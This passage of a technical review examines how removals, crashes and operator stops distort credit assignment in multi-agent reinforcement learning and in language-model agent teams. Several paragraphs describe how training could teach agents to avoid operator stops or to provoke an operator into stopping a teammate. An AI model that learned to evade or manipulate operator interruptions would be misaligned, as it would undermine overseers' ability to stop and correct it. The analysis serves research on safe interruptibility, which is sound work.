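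A shared policy can spread the error even if the critics are separate. In Yu and colleagues' version of MAPPO, one update averages all the agents' learning signals. A's data favours the long job by 0.39 and B's data favours the immediate point by 0.51. With equal amounts of data, the average favours the immediate point by 0.06, so the shared policy learns to take it for both agents.

Adding an agent ID to the network's input would let the policy learn different behaviour for A and B, but B's values would still be wrong. Continuing B's return after its removal corrects those values directly. VDN and QMIX largely avoid the problem because they train a single team value on a single return. With these methods, the corresponding mistake would be to end the whole episode when one agent is removed.

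The software can also directly apply one agent's ending to its teammates. Kaplowitz and colleagues' model predicts a discount factor for each agent, which falls to zero when the episode ends, and gives every agent the average of these predictions. This is harmless in their StarCraft tasks, where one unit's death doesn't count as an ending. But if a designer coded the removal of one agent out of five as an ending, the whole team's discount factor would fall from 0.997 to about 0.80 on that step.

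Frequently removing an agent also leaves less data about it. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) raises the possibility that players who survive longer get more practice and so pull further ahead, although this didn't happen in 100 million steps of training. In a team with a shared policy, the network would learn mostly from the agents that operators rarely stop.

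### Deaths and outside stops

Researchers designed these methods for removals that are part of the task. For example, a StarCraft unit dies because enemies attack it and its team fails to protect it, and the team should learn from that. In *Tackling Uncertainties in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Integration of Agent Termination Dynamics*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) argue that it is unrealistic to blame a death only on the policy of the agent that died, because every agent's actions affect the outcome. They penalize the whole team during training, based on how many agents are dead now and how many are likely to be dead later. Their method learned faster and performed better than existing ones in StarCraft battles.

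If the software counted an operator's stops as deaths, the same penalty would teach the whole team to avoid being stopped. Continued returns can have a milder version of this effect. In the example where losing B lowers the team's reward from 1 to 0.8 per step, the original site is worth 9.05. Another site that earned 0.92 per step, with no removals, would be worth 9.2, so the team would move there. Moving is the right choice if the removals will continue after training, but a mistake under the uninterrupted target, under which the original site is worth 10.

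In Dungeon Escape, agents trained with MA-POCA learned to sacrifice a teammate because the team earned more reward afterwards. Agents could similarly learn to provoke an operator into stopping one of them. If the stop helped the others earn more reward, MA-POCA would reinforce the actions that led to it.

Most of these methods also assume that a removed agent never comes back. Kaplowitz and colleagues' model only generates sequences in which an agent that loses control never regains it, so it couldn't represent an operator's pause. MA-POCA might handle a pause better, because its critic could treat a returning agent like the new agents in Baton Pass.

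For the uninterrupted target, the software would have to truncate the teammates' returns at the same point as B's and discard the rest of the episode, because the teammates' rewards after the removal come from a smaller team. If each of five agents has a 10% chance of removal on every step, the full team lasts 20 steps in about one episode in 38,000. The agents would learn almost nothing about the later stages of a long task unless the designer also ran some episodes without stops.

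## Do experiments show distorted learning or only a weaker team?

Experiments show that a team usually does worse when one of its agents crashes, leaves or malfunctions, and that training with such losses can change how the team behaves. They don't show that stopping an agent gave its teammates wrong action values, because almost all of them measure only the team's results, and a team that has lost a member tends to earn less even if the remaining agents make the best possible choices.

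### A test that could tell them apart

A researcher could train some teams with stops and others without, then test every team under both conditions. The three earlier one-step examples show what the results might look like. In each, agent A chooses between working and idling, agent B always tries to work, and an operator sometimes stops B. The operator stops B on 40% of steps in the separate jobs example and on 80% in the joint job example. In the triggered stop example, the operator stops B on 80% of the steps on which A works. The table gives the team's average reward per step.

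| Example | Trained without stops, tested without | Trained without stops, tested with | Trained with stops, tested without | Trained with stops, tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate jobs | 5 | 3.8 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Triggered stop | 5 | 2.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Joint job | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

If stops begin only after training, the team earns less in all three examples. A's values haven't changed, so this loss comes entirely from a weaker team. Comparing teams trained with and without stops, in a test that has none, shows whether the stops changed learning. The teams trained with stops earn 3 instead of 5 in the triggered stop and 1 instead of 4 in the joint job, because A has learned to idle. Idling is an error under the uninterrupted target but correct if the stops continue. In the separate jobs, both kinds of team earn 5.

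A study that trains and tests each team under the same conditions compares only the first column with the last. The reward falls in all three examples, including the one with separate jobs, where A always makes the right choice.

Rewards alone can still mislead. In the separate jobs, A's values are 1.2 too low after training with stops, but the team's reward doesn't reveal it. In a longer task, a team that trained with stops might do worse in a stop-free test simply because it had less practice with everyone present. A researcher could check for this by giving both kinds of team the same number of stop-free steps, and could then examine the values themselves:

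1. Save a set of states from test runs of both kinds of team. If the agents' networks have memory, save the agents' histories too.
2. In each saved state, read off A's value for every action from each trained network and compare the rankings.
3. Restart the simulator from the same state, make A take each action in turn, and let the team play on, once with stops and once without. The rewards show which ranking is correct for each target.

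Answering this question would take several training runs of each kind, because even teams trained the same way can settle on different ways of working together.

A limited literature search found no experiment that compares teammates' learned values after training with and without stops. Colby and colleagues ran a congestion experiment with a similar design, but it used random exploration instead of stops and measured team reward rather than learned values. Teams in that experiment did best when about as many agents acted at random as had done so in training.

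### Effects that pass through teammates

Stopping an agent can reduce its team's reward because the agent's work is missing or because its teammates react badly. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to separate such effects. In the paper's main example, an AI system recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can stop the system by overriding a recommendation.

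Suppose the system recommended treatment C and the patient died, but would probably have survived if it had recommended treatment E. E may be the better treatment, or it may have prompted the clinician to step in with something else. To find out how much of the difference passes through the clinician, the researchers compare three imagined worlds:

- In the alternative world, the system recommends E and everyone reacts naturally.
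- In the actual world, it recommends C.
- In the mixed world, it recommends C and later takes the same actions as in the actual world, but the clinician does what they would have done in the alternative world.

The agent-specific effect is

P(patient survives in the mixed world) − P(patient survives in the actual world)

When the question is about one patient whose outcome is known, the second term is simply 0 or 1.

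The same comparison works for a stop, with rewards in place of probabilities. Suppose B earns the team 3 points on the first step and A earns it 2 on the second. If an operator stops B, A spends the second step looking for B, and the team earns 0 instead of 5. In the mixed world, B works but A still looks for it, so the team earns 3. Of the 5 points lost to the stop, 2 come from A's reaction.

Nobody observes the same patient under both treatments. Suppose 60% of patients survive under C and 80% under E. These rates are consistent with E saving anywhere from 50% to 100% of the patients who died under C. Triantafyllou and colleagues resolve this with an assumption called noise monotonicity. It treats chance as a hidden random number behind each state and action, and requires that the possible values of each state or action have a fixed order, so that a higher number never produces a value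 earlier in that order, whatever happened before. In this example, every patient who survives under C would then also survive under E, so E would have saved exactly 50% of those who died under C.

The researchers prove that this assumption is enough to calculate the effect from recorded data and a known order. They also prove that a model satisfying it can reproduce the behaviour of any multi-agent system of the kind they study, so recorded data can't show whether the assumption is true. An experimenter with a simulator can instead replay the same random numbers in all three worlds, which is easier.

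The first experiment used a task with a known causal structure. Six agents crossed a small network and tried to end up in pairs at its three exits. Small errors in estimating how often each agent acted at random did little harm, but assuming the wrong order could make the results much less accurate.

In the sepsis experiment, 9,197 alternative actions by the AI system or the clinician would each have saved a simulated patient who had died, with a probability of at least 0.8. When the clinician's trust in the system was fairly high (0.6, where 1 means never overriding it), the clinician-specific effect was above 0.75 for nearly 40% of the system's alternative actions. Much of the apparent benefit of a different recommendation therefore came from the clinician's response to it. The effect fell to zero when the clinician never overrode the system. An older measure of the effect through the clinician,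 which compares only two scenarios, could be nonzero even then.

All the policies in these experiments were fixed, so the results describe how agents respond to one another, not how they learn. A nonzero effect doesn't imply that any agent learned the wrong values, since A is right to stop working on a joint job when B is off. To detect a change in learning, a researcher would have to calculate the effect for teams trained with and without stops and compare A's reactions.

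### How much of the loss is unavoidable?

*Model-Free Learning and Optimal Policy Design in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2023) treats a team that has lost an agent as facing a new decision problem, with its own states, actions and rewards. The right standard for that team is therefore the best result its remaining members could achieve, which may be well below the full team's score.

Saleh Abadi and Soh cite a result from a task where agents had to cover an area. Removing one agent increased the completion time by about 50%, and removing two nearly tripled it. They take this as evidence that learned coordination fails when the team changes. But three agents that divided the work perfectly would also take 50% longer after losing one and three times as long after losing two, so in a team of that size the figures would not be evidence of a coordination failure.

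Shi and colleagues come closest to the full comparison. In their simulation, three agents chase a moving target and must stay within communication range of one another. The researchers first trained a team without faults, using MADDPG, an actor-critic method in which each agent's critic sees everyone's observations and actions. The team completed the task in 87.2% of tests without a fault but in 38.2% when one agent failed at step 5. In an example run, the two remaining agents got close to the target but wandered in a corner while it escaped.

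Their method, AACFT, trains with faults and uses attention, so each network can learn which teammates' information to rely on. It completed the task in 84.1% of tests without a fault and 78.9% with a fault at step 5. If both sets of figures come from the same version of the task, two agents can succeed far more often than 38.2% of the time, and at least 41 of the 49 percentage points that the first team lost were due to poor preparation rather than the missing agent.

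The figures also suggest that training with faults did little harm to ordinary performance, since 84.1% is about 3 points below 87.2%. However, the two methods use different networks, and the paper doesn't name the version of the task behind AACFT's figures. AACFT's agents also receive a signal that shows whether a teammate has failed. A fair test would train the same network, with the same signal, both with and without faults.

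Shi and colleagues also examined attention in the trained networks. Before a fault, each critic spread its attention fairly evenly across the three agents. After agent 2 failed, the critics for agents 1 and 3 shifted their attention from agent 2 to agent 1. In another version of the task, agent 2 had to reach a failed teammate and recover its resources. Agent 2's policy network attended entirely to that teammate's location until it had recovered the resources, and afterwards to the target. This shows that the networks respond to faults, but a network can attend to the right information and still learn the wrong value from it.

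Agents can also keep using what they learned in a full team. In *Transferable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Participating Agents* (2022), one agent dropped out of a navigation task partway through training. The remaining agents, whose networks ignore missing teammates, earned high rewards immediately. A model trained from scratch needed 70,000 episodes to match them.

### Does training with crashes harm ordinary play?

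Zhao and colleagues trained StarCraft teams with QMIX, the value decomposition method, with and without crashes. A crashed unit acted at random for the whole battle instead of doing nothing. In the simplest version of crash training, each unit had a 1% chance of crashing in every battle. The table shows the percentage of battles won in tests with crash rates of 1% and 10%, averaged over five training runs and followed by the standard deviation. The researchers tested each trained team 128 times.

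| Map | No crashes in training, 1% in test | 1% in training, 1% in test | No crashes in training, 10% in test | 1% in training, 10% in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 67.0 ± 15.5 | 84.8 ± 11.8 | 56.9 ± 15.3 | 72.0 ± 13.8 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s5z | 85.3 ± 11.0 | 86.9 ± 2.1 | 43.6 ± 11.3 | 45.8 ± 2.0 |
| 8m_vs_5z | 94.1 ± 2.3 | 86.9 ± 5.4 | 71.6 ± 2.9 | 65.6 ± 4.4 |
| 8s_vs_3s5z | 88.6 ± 5.7 | 87.5 ± 5.8 | 68.6 ± 4.9 | 62.0 ± 7.3 |

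Crash training raised the win rate by 17.8 points on 3s_vs_5z, where the team has three units, and lowered it by 7.2 points on 8m_vs_5z, where it has eight. The researchers didn't report a test without crashes on either map, so we can't tell whether crash training changed ordinary play.

With three units and a 1% crash rate, 97% of battles have no crash. Even if crash training turned every battle with a crash from a loss into a win, the win rate would rise by only 3 points, so most of the 17.8-point gain must have come from battles without a crash. With eight units, about 7.7% of battles have a crash. The 7.2-point fall could have come from those battles alone only if the team won nearly all of them without crash training and lost nearly all of them with it.

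Zhao and colleagues' win rates at crash rates of 1%, 5% and 10% also allow a rough estimate of the missing crash-free win rates. If a team's win rate falls linearly as the share of battles with a crash rises, the crash-free win rate on 3s_vs_5z would be about 68% without crash training and 85% with it. On 8m_vs_5z, it would be about 98% without crash training and 92% with it.

Distorted learning could explain the fall on 8m_vs_5z, but two things count against it. If crashes distorted learning, the distortion should grow as crashes become more common in training, but teams trained at crash rates of 1%, 5% and 10% won 86.9%, 89.1% and 90.0% of battles on this map when tested at a 1% crash rate. Chance could also explain part of both this fall and the gain on 3s_vs_5z. With five runs of each kind, the fall is about 2.7 standard errors and the gain about 2, and these are the two largest changes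 among four maps.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the maps they designed, including 8m_vs_5z, are easy enough for ordinary training to cope with a few crashes. A low fixed crash rate may therefore mostly add noise to learning. This noise could leave a team playing worse after the same two million training steps without giving it the wrong values in the long run.

The researchers also describe how crashes might improve play. On 8s_vs_3s5z, a team given ordinary training attacked continuously, which usually worked when all its units were available. A team trained with crashes split into two groups. One drew some enemies away by attacking and stepping back, while the other concentrated its fire on the rest. They argue that agents have little reason to look for a better strategy once they find a simple one that wins, and that harder training can push them to keep looking.

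*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) reports a similar pattern when teams train to cope with changes in their environment. This training didn't necessarily reduce performance in the original environment and sometimes improved it. On 3s_vs_5z, a small amount of robustness training significantly improved performance under changed conditions, but too much made the agents overly cautious and reduced their performance.

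Zhao and colleagues' best method, the coach that adjusts the crash rate to the team's performance, avoided the fall on 8m_vs_5z. Its teams won 94.2% of battles there and 88.6% on 3s_vs_5z when tested at a 1% crash rate. The researchers chose the coach's two main settings by trying many combinations, and other combinations gave win rates as low as 78.4% on 3s_vs_5z.

The two-robot button task included a test without crashes. Robots trained with crashes touched both buttons, as did robots trained without them, so training with crashes didn't stop robots from completing the ordinary task. The layout never changed, and the paper doesn't include the number of steps each pair took, so a small loss of efficiency could have gone unnoticed.

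### Do noisy losses show wrong credit?

Saleh Abadi and Soh argue that changes in a team directly cause agents to assign credit wrongly. They trained agents to fight simulated fires on a 3 × 3 grid, using MAPPO and DQN (Q-learning with a neural network). The agents stay in one place and either fight a fire or do nothing. In one version, agents sometimes have to stop fighting to refill their tanks or repair equipment. Other versions vary the fires, the agents' abilities or everything at once.

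After 160,000 training episodes in each version, agents earned less when teammates could be absent than when nothing changed. The training losses, which measure how far the networks' predictions are from their targets, were also noisier and fell more slowly. Across the versions with changes, training took about 1.2 times as long to converge as when nothing changed.

The reward may be lower simply because an agent that is refilling its tank can't fight a fire, and the team loses points for fires that burn out. Even a team with perfect values would probably earn less, just as the reward in the separate jobs falls from 5 to 3.8 although A keeps making the right choice. Saleh Abadi and Soh interpret the fall as a loss of cooperation, but they didn't test the agents trained with absences in the version without absences.

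Noisy losses are also weak evidence of distorted learning. If A has learned exactly the right values in the separate jobs at a stop rate of 0.4, it predicts 3.8 for working, but each reward is 5 or 2, so its average squared error stays at 2.16 however long it trains. In the triggered stop, A learns to idle. After that, the operator never stops B and the reward is always 3. A's error on those steps falls to zero even though it has learned the wrong preference under the uninterrupted target.

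| Example after training with stops | Squared prediction error for A's preferred action | A's preference under the uninterrupted target |
|---|---|---|
| Separate jobs | 2.16 | Correct |
| Triggered stop | 0 | Wrong |
| Joint job, stop rate 0.5 | 4 | Correct |
| Joint job, stop rate 0.8 | 0 | Wrong |

In these examples, the loss is high when A's preference is correct and low when it is wrong. A noisy loss shows that results are hard to predict from the network's input, and a random absence is enough to cause that.

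Slower convergence fits the same explanation, since an agent needs more samples to estimate a noisier average. It could also result from wrong credit, for example if a teammate's absence temporarily makes a good action look bad. To distinguish these explanations, Saleh Abadi and Soh would need to compare the agents' preferences in the same states after training with and without absences. They would also need more varied tests, because all 250 evaluation runs used the same random seed.

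In Cohen and colleagues' dragon task, agents trained with PPO increasingly avoided the sacrifice that would have helped the team. This is stronger evidence of a change in learning, but the error was in the credit assigned to the removed agent, not in its teammates' values.

### Choosing when an agent malfunctions

Mguni and colleagues show that the timing of malfunctions affects what a team learns. In their method, MARTA, a learned component called the Switcher triggers the malfunctions. In a traffic task, the Switcher learned to concentrate malfunctions at intersections and where vehicles enter or leave. When the researchers replaced the Switcher with a random trigger in a pursuit task, the agents performed much worse.

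The method improved results under malfunctions in every environment the researchers tested. Combined with QMIX, it raised the average return from 395 to 480 in the pursuit task, from 1.14 to 2.45 in StarCraft battles with three units, and from 4.18 to 4.57 in battles with eight. The researchers note that a single failure matters more in a small team because fewer teammates can compensate.

Each of these averages covers three training runs. The largest percentage gain, 116.7%, came from combining the method with VDN in the three-unit battles. The return rose from 2.57 to 5.57, but the 2.57 figure had a standard deviation of 3.14, so the size of this gain is very uncertain.

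All of these returns come from tests with malfunctions, so they show how well teams cope with faults but not how training with MARTA affected ordinary play. There is some evidence that this training slowed learning at first. In the traffic task, teams trained with MARTA and QMIX finished with a better return than teams trained with QMIX alone (−48.2 against −54.2), but their total return over training was 42% worse because they improved more slowly early on.

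Because the Switcher responds to the state of the task, its malfunctions can resemble triggered stops. If a vehicle is more likely to malfunction when it approaches an intersection, its teammates might learn to handle a failure there or to stay away from intersections. Either could raise the return, but tests without malfunctions would help to tell them apart, because vehicles that had learned to stay away would still wait or take longer routes.

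### Disturbing one agent or the whole team

The largest relevant study trained all its teams without disturbances. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments on tasks such as controlling robot hands, small flying robots, traffic lights and the voltage of a power grid. They combined 18 tasks, 34 training set-ups and 27 test conditions, with five training runs of each kind.

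Some of their tests closely resemble stops. To disturb an agent's actions, they mixed its policy π with a disturbing policy π̂:

(1 − ε) π(a) + ε π̂(a)

This has the same form as the formula for a stop, with ε as the stop rate and π̂ as the stop policy. The disturbing policy was either random or meant to do as much damage as possible. The researchers used ε = 0.2 when they disturbed one agent and ε = 0.1 when they disturbed all of them.

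Li and colleagues found that a team's performance when one agent was disturbed was a poor guide to its performance when all of them were. They describe the two as uncorrelated, but their statistical test shows only that results for disturbances of different scope were less closely related than results for disturbances of the same scope. Still, a team that copes well with one stopped agent may not cope with several partly unreliable ones, or vice versa.

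They also measured recovery separately, by starting a new episode from the state the team had reached after a disturbance and letting it run without further interference. For stops, this would show how well a team performs once the operator hands back control, apart from any reward lost during the stop. Some teams performed well under continuous disturbance but recovered poorly from unusual states, possibly because they had rarely encountered such states in training.

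In their experiments, teams trained with MADDPG withstood disturbed actions better than teams trained with MAPPO or a related method. The researchers attribute this to MADDPG's random exploration, which continues throughout training. Occasional stops in training might have the same benefit. But the methods differ in many other ways, and when the researchers varied only MADDPG's exploration noise, the effect of more noise depended on the task.

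They also found that a team's ability to cope with disturbances could keep changing after its ordinary performance had levelled off. Two teams with the same score in undisturbed tests may therefore have learned quite different things, which is another reason to compare their values directly.

Training settings can easily hide or imitate the effect of stops. In 9 of the 18 tasks, settings such as learning rates and activation functions had a stronger effect than the learning method. Picking the best settings for each task improved ordinary performance by an average of 53%. Shi and colleagues' study changes the network as well as the faults, so its results can't show that the faults alone caused the difference.

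### Comparing values directly

Researchers can already compare teammates' values in the same state. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reason that agents trained on a shared reward should expect about the same return from the same situation. Their method, DisQ, takes each agent's highest Q-value in a starting state and adds up the differences between all pairs of agents. If one agent expects a return of 100 and its only teammate expects 20, the total is 80. A large total, which they call a Q-value gap, suggests that the agents may fail to coordinate.

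DisQ runs a test only from starting states whose total is in roughly the top 10%. In a task where one agent tells another which landmark to go to, a version of DisQ that also searched for difficult starting positions found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. The method was less successful elsewhere. In one three-agent task, testing from random starting states with large gaps found fewer failures than ordinary random testing.

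Gross and colleagues didn't study stops, and their measure would need to change to detect a stop's effect. Suppose A and B are independent Q-learners in the separate jobs, and each records the actions it executes. At a stop rate of 0.4, A values working at 3.8 because B is sometimes stopped. B values working at 5 because it records that action only on steps when the operator didn't stop it. Their values differ by 1.2, although both agents prefer the right action.

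In the joint job at a stop rate of 0.8, A learns to idle. The team then earns 1 whatever B does, so both agents' highest values settle at 1. The gap is therefore zero, even though A's preference has flipped. The gap compares how much the two agents expect to earn, but a stop's effect on behaviour depends on how one agent ranks its own actions.

A more suitable measure would be A's value for working minus its value for idling, compared between teams trained with and without stops. In the separate jobs, the difference is 2 with or without stops. In the joint job, it is 3 without stops and −0.2 at a stop rate of 0.8. Researchers can calculate this difference directly for methods that give each agent its own action values. MAPPO's critic estimates only the value of a state, so a researcher would have to compare each policy's action probabilities, then measure the rewards by restarting the simulator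 from the same state.

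## Does removing a language-model agent measure what it contributed?

Removing an agent from a team of language models shows how much the team gains from having that agent, but not how good any one of its messages was. For example, a planner gets credit for a mediocre plan if it is still better than no plan.

### Training a team from one final score

Teams of language models often work in a fixed order. For example, one agent writes a plan, a second reads it and writes a solution, and a third checks the solution and gives the final answer. Each agent's action is a whole message. On maths problems, a program compares the final answer with the correct one and gives the team a shared reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

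GRPO is a common policy gradient method that trains without a critic. The model answers the same question several times, and the average reward of these runs serves as the baseline. MAGRPO extends this to teams by giving every message in a run the same advantage. If a team is right in 3 of 8 runs, the baseline is 0.375, so each message in a correct run gets an advantage of 0.625 and each message in an incorrect run gets −0.375. A planner whose plan was wrong still gets 0.625 if the next agent ignored the plan and found the right answer.

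COMA handles this problem by averaging over an agent's possible actions, but nobody can list every possible message. A designer has to sample a few alternatives or pick a default, such as an empty message. Of the 84 works surveyed in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), only two gave learning signals to individual messages, and only one of those, C3, estimated what would have happened with a different message.

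### Removing the Thinker

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* presents a method called CCPO for a team of two. The Thinker writes out some reasoning, and the Solver reads it and answers. To measure the Thinker's credit, the software also asks the Solver to answer the same question without the Thinker's message:

Δ = R_joint − R_solo

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the credit is 1 when only the joint answer is right, −1 when only the solo answer is right, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong. This is a difference reward with an empty message as the default action, except that the Solver writes a new answer instead of repeating its old one. The software then rescales the credits, squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1, and subtracts their average across the runs for that question.

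The same method can't measure the Solver's credit, because without the Solver there would be no answer. The Solver's reward is instead a weighted average of the joint and solo scores, after rescaling. The joint score counts for more if the Thinker has usually helped. If the Thinker has made no difference on average, the two scores count equally.

The researchers trained several models on maths problems and compared CCPO with a shared reward. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two test sets, with GRPO as the training method in both cases.

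| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

The gains on MATH500 are between 5 and 11 problems out of 500, and each figure comes from a single training run. When combined with another training method, GSPO, CCPO raised one model's MATH500 score by 1.4 points and lowered another's by 2.6. CCPO also uses more computation than training with a shared reward, because it needs the extra solo answers.

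Better credit for the Thinker may not explain all CCPO's gain. The researchers removed the Thinker from three CCPO-trained teams during testing, and scores on MATH500 fell from 61.0% to 56.4%, from 53.4% to 52.0% and from 77.6% to 76.0%. In the last two cases, the Solver alone did as well as the whole team trained with a shared reward, so CCPO may have helped mainly by producing a better Solver.

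The paper proves that subtracting the solo score leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged. It also gives a condition under which the subtraction reduces noise compared with a shared reward that has no baseline, but GRPO already has a baseline. Suppose the team gets a question right 60% of the time and the Solver alone gets it right 40% of the time. Each score has a variance of 0.24. Because the software samples the two answers independently, the difference between the scores has a variance of 0.48, so subtracting the solo score doubles the noise on that question.

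### What later agents read

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) object that removing an agent changes what every later agent reads. If the planner is removed, a Solver that normally works from a plan has none. Its score then measures how well it performs without a plan, rather than whether this plan was better than the others the planner might have written.

Let o be the text that a later agent reads, and V(o) the team's expected reward once the agent has read it. The text has one probability distribution when the earlier agent is present and another when its message is empty. Chen and colleagues define the bias from removal as

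B = E_present[V(o)] − E_removed[V(o)]

They prove two limits. The first concerns the distance between the two distributions, measured as the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of texts. If the later agent's prompt includes the message word for word, this distance is at least

1 − (probability that the agent would have written an empty message)

If an agent never writes an empty message, the distance is 1, its maximum, and the later agent reads something in the removal run that it would never read in a normal run. The second limit is that B is at most this distance times the gap between the highest and lowest values of V. B can still be zero if the later agent does equally well with or without the message.

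The number of runs doesn't appear in the definition of B. More runs give a more precise estimate of each average, but the difference between the averages stays the same.

Suppose a planner writes one of three equally likely plans, which lead to a correct answer 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. Without a plan, the team is right 40% of the time. After the second plan, a checker writes one of two equally likely notes, which lead to a correct answer 70% and 50% of the time. Without a note, the final agent is less confused and answers correctly 80% of the time.

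| Message | Chance of a correct answer | Correct advantage | Credit from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Plan 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Plan 3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Note 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Note 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

The correct advantage compares each message with the average for that agent, which is 0.6 for both agents. Removal adds 0.2 to every plan's credit and subtracts 0.2 from every note's. The three plans stay in the right order, and so do the two notes, but the checker's better note now has the same credit as the planner's worst plan.

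This objection is consistent with CCPO's proof. The offset doesn't depend on which plan the planner wrote, so it cancels out of the planner's average update, as any baseline does. CCPO's last step, subtracting the average credit for each question, also removes most of it. But the offset distorts comparisons of credit across agents or decisions. For example, if a designer kept only messages with positive credit as training examples, the data would include the mediocre second plan and neither of the checker's notes.

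The removal score is the right one for other decisions, such as whether to drop the checker. The team does better without it, and a designer can't see this from the correct advantages in the table.

Chen and colleagues measured the bias on 150 questions by removing the first message in a team of three. On 52 questions where that message strongly influenced the final answer and the sampled messages differed in value, the bias averaged 0.20 in size, but positive and negative cases nearly cancelled, leaving a mean of 0.02. Some of the 0.20 is probably sampling noise. Even with no bias, two averages of 16 runs each would typically differ by about 0.14 if the team was right half the time.

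### Replacing a message instead

C3, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, replaces a message with another that the same agent might have written. It has four steps:

1. Restore the record of everything the team had written before the message.
2. Sample several alternative messages from the agent.
3. Let the rest of the team continue from each alternative to a final score, once or several times.
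4. Credit each alternative with its average score minus the average score of the other alternatives.

Because every alternative is a message the agent could really have sent, the later agents never face an artificial gap.

In training, the first agent writes two plans and the second writes four answers to each. Suppose three answers to the first plan are right and one answer to the second is right. The first plan gets a credit of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the second plan gets −0.5. Each correct answer to the first plan gets 1 − 2/3 = 0.33, because two of the other three answers were also right. The correct answer to the second plan gets 1 − 0 = 1, because the other three were wrong. The agents write 10 messages in total, whereas eight separate runs would take 16.

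The method gives the correct credit on average only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, memory contents and the choice of which agent acts next. The software can redraw anything random, which adds noise. But if an agent has changed a database that the software can't restore, the rerun starts from a different situation, and the credit is no longer guaranteed to be correct on average.

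An operator's stops would have to meet the same condition. The software can redraw random stops in each rerun, but if an operator stopped the Solver because of something in the plan, we can't tell from the record whether they would also have stopped it after a different plan.

Chen and colleagues tested how well C3 ranks four alternative messages in a team of two. To get a reference ranking, they ran each alternative to the end 16 more times. With four runs per alternative, C3's rankings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. A critic trained on the same kind of data reached 0.29, and it stayed below C3 even when trained on up to four times as much data. Two separate references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 was already close to the practical maximum.

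The noise in a credit depends on how many runs each message gets, not directly on the size of the team. With n alternatives and c runs of each, its variance is

σ² n / (c (n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the final score for a given message. If the team is right half the time, four alternatives with four runs each give a standard deviation of about 0.29. That is as large as the difference between neighbouring plans in the table.

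Contributions are harder to measure in long chains because a single early message may matter very little. The researchers split the runs for the first message into two halves and compared the resulting rankings, which had a correlation of 0.64 in a two-agent chain, 0.15 with five agents and 0.01 with ten. In the longest chain, the first agent only restated the problem, so there was hardly any difference between its messages to detect.

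In training, C3 reached 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO and 69.3% for MAPPO, which uses a centralised critic. Each figure is an average over five training runs. C3's advantage over MAGRPO was 8.28 points (95% confidence interval 7.48 to 9.08). On three other problem sets, the differences between the two were too small to rule out chance.

Much of this gain may come from learning to write shorter messages. The main experiment limited each message to 512 tokens (short pieces of text). When the researchers raised the limit to 2,048, the model scored 88.5% before training. Training with C3 raised the score to 89.5%, and training with MAPPO raised it to 88.9%. MAGRPO reached 89.0% but later collapsed, finishing at 1.9%. C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO. The experiments with the higher limit had only one training run per method.

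None of the experiments trained a team with CCPO, so they don't show how much the bias from removal harms learning. Similar comparisons can also help an orchestrator, an agent that sets up a team and divides the work. In *COLLATOR* (2026), crediting an orchestrator's individual choices, such as each agent's role, raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 points on three benchmarks and cut the text the other agents produced by 10% to 32%.

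### A cheaper estimate

C3 needs a final score for every continuation. That is cheap for a maths answer but expensive if scoring requires a long test or a robot. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, avoid the extra scores by fitting a simple model of the reward to runs the team has already completed. In its basic form, the model is a sum:

f(a₁, …, a_K) = φ₁(a₁) + … + φ_K(a_K)

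Here φₖ(aₖ) is the estimated contribution of agent k's action, as in VDN. But the agents act in order, so an early action can also change what later agents do. COSAC therefore has the later agents write imaginary continuations and scores them with the fitted model. An agent's credit is the direct effect from its own term plus the indirect effect from the change in later agents' terms.

Suppose a planner writes a detailed plan, worth 0.1, or a short one, worth 0, with equal probability. A programmer then writes code with tests, worth 0.6, or without tests, worth 0.2. The programmer writes tests 80% of the time after a detailed plan and 30% of the time after a short one.

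- The direct effect of a detailed plan is 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, because the planner's average contribution is 0.05.
- The programmer contributes 0.52 on average after a detailed plan and 0.32 after a short one, or 0.42 overall. The indirect effect is therefore 0.52 − 0.42 = 0.10.

The detailed plan gets a total credit of 0.15, most of it for what the programmer did next.

These credits are correct if the reward is a sum. Deshmukh and colleagues show that otherwise the possible error depends on how much the model's mistakes vary with the agent's own action and how strongly that action changes later agents' behaviour. They tested this with a game in which two agents earn 1 if their numbers are both odd or both even, and lose 1 otherwise. COSAC with the basic model did worse than a shared reward. Adding a term for each pair of actions made it do better, but the number of such terms can grow quickly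 in larger teams.

Free text is also difficult because two messages are almost never identical, so the software has to sort messages into groups and estimate a value for each group. In one experiment, the groups were the multiple-choice answers A to D and "no answer". In another, a small language model grouped messages by similarity.

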